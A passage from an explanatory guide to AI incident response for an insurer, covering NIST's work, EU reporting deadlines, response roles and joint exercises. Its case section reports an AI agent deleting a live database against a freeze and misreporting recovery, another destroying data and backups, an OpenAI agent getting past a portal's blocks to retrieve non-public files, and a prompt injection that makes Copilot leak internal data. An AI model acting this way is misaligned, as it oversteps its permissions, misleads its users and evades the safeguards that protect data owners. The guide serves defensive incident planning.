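NIST has begun to work on this gap. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and in the autumn it published the results as Internal Report 8621. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to adapt SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. This work has no deadlines. The current edition of SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues,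 focuses on cybersecurity.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for the workshop, gives working definitions of AI cybersecurity incidents and AI-induced incidents. An AI cybersecurity incident endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of connected systems and data, without lawful authority. Prompt injection and data poisoning are examples. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, as when a model gives a confident false answer or fails in critical infrastructure.

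Some events fit both definitions. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) counts misuse as a security incident if a hosted model was not supposed to serve the request. Separate guidance still makes sense, since tracing an intruder and correcting 200 wrong refusals take different skills. But the insurer needs a single way to report both, because the person who notices a problem usually can't tell which kind it is.

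### Problems that set off no alert

Suppose a supplier's update makes the claims assistant wrongly refuse 2 per cent of claims, or 10 a day. Nobody has broken in, so no security alert goes off. If one in five affected customers complains, the insurer gets two complaints a day. Six people answer complaints, so each sees one of these cases about every three days, treats it as an ordinary mistake and corrects it. After 20 working days, the assistant has refused 200 genuine claims, 160 of the affected customers have not complained, and nobody has opened an incident.

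ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants warned that conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. A wrong refusal is even harder to detect because it breaks no access rule. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, assumes that incidents are inevitable and recommends better detection as well as prevention. It finds that existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately cover AI systems when nobody can observe the reasons for their decisions.

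The insurer can use complaints to detect incidents. If all six people enter wrongful refusals in one list, and the third similar case in a week opens an incident, the response starts on the second day of complaints. The threshold has to be above the usual weekly number of such complaints. If that number is four, a threshold of three would open incidents every week, and people would soon ignore them.

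### From the first sign to a new risk decision

One person has to run the response. The CISO and the head of governance can draw up a rota so that an incident lead is always on duty and has a contact in each team.

| Step | Who decides | What the insurer settles beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Anyone may open an incident | One telephone number and mailbox; thresholds for complaints, errors and unusual payments |
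| Classify | Incident lead, with one person from each team | Severity levels based on harm |
| Limit or switch off | Specialist on duty for payments and outgoing mail; head of claims for everything else | Which switches exist and who may use them at night |
| Preserve evidence | CISO | What to save, where, and who may read it |
| Find affected people | Head of claims | How to search past decisions, and who checks the results |
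| Notify | Head of governance | Contacts, deadlines and draft messages |
| Restore | Head of claims, once the CISO confirms the tests | Release criteria and a version known to be clean |
| Change the risk decision | Head of claims within the tolerance, management beyond it | Which findings reopen an entry in the register |

A template plan from the City of San José recommends that a public agency use an agreed risk matrix to set the level of response. The level determines who takes part, from elected officials and communications staff to insurers and the police. For the claims assistant, the insurer should base the level on the harm, since the cause may remain unknown for days. It might choose the highest level if any medical data has leaked or if more than 50 customers are waiting for money. Until the teams have ruled out either an attack or a fault, they should investigate both.

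The specialist on duty can stop payments without asking because a false alarm does little harm. Two hours without automatic payments delays at most about 125 claims, which staff could clear in a day. Stopping the whole assistant is more disruptive, so the head of claims decides. Isolating one computer may not be enough, because an agent can keep acting through other connected services. Participants in the workshop therefore discussed containing an agent by removing its permissions. At the insurer, this means withdrawing the assistant's access to the payment tool, the customer database and the mail server.

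Before anyone repairs or restarts the assistant, the specialists save the prompts, outputs, tool calls and versions, as testers do. They also save the examples the assistant looked up and its permissions at the time. Microsoft notes that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. If a fault appears in 10 per cent of runs, an engineer needs 29 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, since the chance of missing it every time is 0.9²⁹, or just under 0.05.

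The insurer's stored prompts and outputs contain customers' letters and medical invoices. Workshop participants recognised the conflict between keeping such records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The insurer could suspend deletion only for the claims under investigation, give three named people access and have the governance team set a date for deleting the copies. It should make these rules before an incident, because a lawyer and a forensic specialist are unlikely to agree on them while responding to one.

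Many of the people affected won't complain, so the claims department has to find them by looking at what the assistant did. In the case of the twelve neighbours with the burst pipe, the insurer could list every claim the assistant had closed as a duplicate of a different policyholder's claim. If there were 180 such claims, checking them at five minutes each would take 15 hours, or one working day for two people.

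After restoring the service, the teams still have to correct the assumptions behind its approval. If staff took three weeks to notice wrongly closed claims, rather than the two days recorded in the register, the head of claims has to reconsider whether the assistant may close claims on its own.

### Four cases

In June 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. An outsider could send an employee an email with planted instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could pass internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers were affected.

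The technical failure was that Copilot processed a stranger's email together with confidential documents, and its safeguards neither recognised the email's instructions nor stopped the information from leaving. The governance failure is harder to locate, partly because there is no known victim. Customers couldn't repair Copilot, but they could decide what it was allowed to read. A company that gave it access to board papers without considering outside email had unknowingly accepted a risk. Because Microsoft's repair required nothing from customers, a security team could easily have filed the notice away, but somebody still had to check the company's own records for signs of a leak.

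In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore them. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

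The agent ignored the instruction, which was a technical failure. Governance also failed, because the freeze existed only as text in a conversation while the agent still had permission to delete live data. Monitoring for intruders would have missed the deletion, as with the claims closed after the burst pipe. Lemkin found out because he was working with the application at the time, but a company that runs agents overnight might find out from its customers.

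IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a case from May 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An AI agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database. The backups offered no protection because the agent could delete them too, and did. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

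The best-documented case is the Medicare breach in Australia, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It got past the blocks on a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

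There were technical failures on both sides. OpenAI let an agent with reduced safeguards reach the live internet, and the agency that runs the portal, Services Australia, had an old system with a weakness that let someone without an account read internal files. But the delays that followed were failures of governance:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it internally | Up to 54 days |
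| From that record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's security team looked at it | 35.5 hours |
| From the email until the agency took the portal offline | About 5.6 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute knew | 9 days |

Reports that use the US date put the breach on 18 June. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* therefore counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's email. The email went to a mailbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day and which also attracted hoaxes. That was a poor arrangement, but it accounts for only a day and a half of the 88 days between the breach and the portal's shutdown, and OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay.

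Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That reasoning has some merit, because a vague warning can take the recipient days to investigate. Services Australia needed five days to confirm the weakness even with a description of it. But a short email in August saying that an agent had entered the portal, and that OpenAI didn't yet know what it had read, would have let the agency take a statistics website offline a month earlier. Kwon concluded that it is better to inform people even when the information is incomplete. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach on its own.

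The agency's security staff handled the email as a conventional intrusion. They checked the weakness, searched the logs and classified the impact as low, which was reasonable for a portal without patients' records. A briefing for the minister said the incident had no regulatory implications. The following week, the prime minister announced a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had broken the law. When the minister's office asked whether the AI Safety Institute was involved, the agency's CISO replied that it wasn't, and that the initial response had been "from a cyber incident perspective". OpenAI regarded the same event as a malfunction. If the agency had used a joint classification, someone would probably have asked on the first day what an AI company's agent was doing there and whom else to tell.

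OpenAI has since introduced immediate notification and regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. The recommendations ask officials to consider reporting deadlines for such incidents but don't create a new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

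### One event, several deadlines

Four EU laws set deadlines that could matter to the insurer or its suppliers. These are the deadlines in the original texts of the laws and, for DORA, its detailed reporting rules:

| Law | Who reports what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system reports serious incidents to the market surveillance authority | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
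| NIS2 | Covered organisation reports significant incidents to the national cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident; notification within 72 hours; final report a month after the notification |
| DORA | Financial firm reports major technology incidents to its supervisor | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it; intermediate report 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after the intermediate one |
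| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Company responsible for the data reports breaches of personal data to the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after learning of the breach, where feasible; affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high |

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed most duties for high-risk systems, so the first row should apply to the insurer's pricing assistant only from 2 December 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to extend the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours, require reports only for high-risk breaches, and let companies report under several laws through a single entry point. The insurer should plan for 72 hours unless its lawyers confirm that the longer deadline is in force.

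All of these laws cover more than attacks. Under the GDPR, accidentally sending a medical invoice to the wrong customer can be a breach. A company that responds only to security alerts can therefore miss a legal deadline without knowing it has started to run. If a complaints clerk learns of a leak on Monday and the specialists hear about it on Thursday, a regulator may well count from Monday.

Suppose a man phones the insurer at 9 a.m. on a Monday because the claims assistant has sent him a stranger's medical invoice. At 10 a.m. the insurer warns the cloud company that runs its language model. By 3 p.m. the specialists have traced the leak to a planted instruction, the claims department has found 40 more leaked invoices, and the incident lead classifies the incident as major under DORA. The deadlines then look like this:

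| Due | Report |
|---|---|
| Monday, 7 p.m. | Insurer's first notice under DORA |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Cloud company's early warning, if NIS2 covers it and the incident is significant for its service |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Insurer's report to the data protection authority |
| Thursday, 6 p.m. | Insurer's intermediate report under DORA, if it sent the first notice at 6 p.m. on Monday |

The insurer also has to tell the affected customers without undue delay, since the leak of their medical invoices probably puts them at high risk. The AI Act adds no deadline because the claims assistant isn't a high-risk system. If the pricing assistant had leaked the invoices in 2028, the 15-day limit could apply too, because infringing rules that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident.

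The maker of the extraction program has a separate duty. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required software manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

All four laws in the first table allow an incomplete first report, so the governance team can report before the specialists finish investigating. The two teams should keep one dated list of facts and mark each as confirmed or suspected. Otherwise, they may report the same incident to the supervisor as an attack and to the data protection authority as a software error.

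### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but deployers may use them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

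"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The Medicare breach fits this definition, and Replit's deletion would too if it had happened in an evaluation. EchoLeak doesn't fit, because the instructions came from outside. An insurer that used this definition as its only trigger would therefore miss the prompt injections that worry it most.

Many of the practices themselves carry over to a system in use:

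| Practice | What carries over to the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Build technical controls | Minimal permissions and a list of the only addresses the assistant may contact |
| 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | Severity scores, drills and a channel for outside reports |
| 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Checks on inputs, outputs, tool calls and network traffic; the supplier may not disclose the model's reasoning |
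| 4. Validate and protect the monitors | Attack tests on the alerts, and logs that the assistant can't alter |
| 5. Preserve and analyse evidence | Everything except the model's parameters, which the supplier holds |
| 6. Limit or shut down undesired activity | Switches, withdrawn credentials, and a pause for other assistants with the same weakness |
| 7. Verify containment before restarting | A replay of the incident to see whether the new safeguards would have caught it |
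| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Messages to customers, the supplier and any third party whose system the assistant entered |
| 9. Notify government | The insurer's European deadlines in place of the American ones |
| 10. Share information with the public | A short account, where appropriate, that helps other customers of the same supplier |

Practice 7 includes advice for developers on recovering from an incident during training without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it. The insurer doesn't need this advice because it doesn't train the model, but it can use the rule that agents start or resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also mentions this rule. For the claims assistant, the head of claims can make that decision within the tolerance.

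Near-misses are probably the most useful addition for a deployer. If the model proposes a fraudulent payment and the payment tool blocks it, nobody loses money and the case may never reach the governance team. Ten such cases in a month would show that the insurer depends heavily on a single safeguard.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, criticises the practices from the perspective of affected organisations. About half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, and none of the victims named in the article was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The article also finds that the monitoring practices leave out accounts and access tokens, through which a deployed agent acts. It recommends relying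 on the logs of the systems an agent has used and treating the agent's own description of events only as a claim. Mitiga may benefit commercially from this advice, but the Replit case supports it, since the agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data.

Organisations should also keep their logs long enough to cover delays like those in these cases. OpenAI's email arrived almost twelve weeks after the breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by one of its models. An organisation that deletes its access logs after 60 days could not have checked either company's account against its own records.

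Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. This is still a prediction, but companies can already use the definitions in contracts. The insurer should make sure that any supplier promising to report "control incidents" also promises to report prompt injections.

### Joint exercises

A joint exercise lets both teams find gaps in the plan before a customer does. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make high-stakes decisions about a fictional AI system. An hour's discussion can reveal that two people each expect the other to call the regulator. To find out whether the payment switch works, the insurer also needs a technical drill on a copy of the assistant, followed by a brief test of the real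 switch.

The exercise should begin with a complaint rather than a security alert, and the organisers shouldn't say whether there is an attacker. In the morning, they might give a complaints clerk three letters about refused claims. In the afternoon, the supplier reports that it changed the model last week. An hour later, a specialist finds a suspicious attachment unrelated to the refusals. Teams that conclude too early that there was an attack will spend the rest of the day on the attachment while customers wait for their money.

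The organisers can prepare the copy so that they know the right answers, then measure what the teams find:

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| First complaint until someone opens an incident | 26 hours |
| Decision to stop payments until the last test payment goes through | 35 minutes |
| Affected customers found | 31 of 40 |
| Decisions that an outsider can reconstruct from the saved evidence | 7 of 10 |
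| Classification as a major incident until the first notice is ready | 5 hours, with 4 allowed |
| People on the contact list who answer or have a deputy who does | 9 of 12 |

The insurer should judge the exercise by the individual figures rather than by how quickly the teams close the incident, because each figure helps identify a specific problem to fix. The teams could close the incident after four hours by overlooking nine customers. Those customers may have had claims in a category that nobody searched, and the late notice may have waited for a lawyer who was travelling.

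The insurer can test how it handles outside warnings with hardly any preparation. Someone outside the company emails a realistic warning to its public security address on a Saturday morning, and the organisers record how long it takes to reach someone authorised to stop payments. In the Medicare case, 35.5 hours passed before anyone looked at the email. If the insurer takes about as long, its assumption that staff can stop a fraud within 24 hours doesn't hold for outside warnings, and the head of claims has to reconsider the decision that relies on it.
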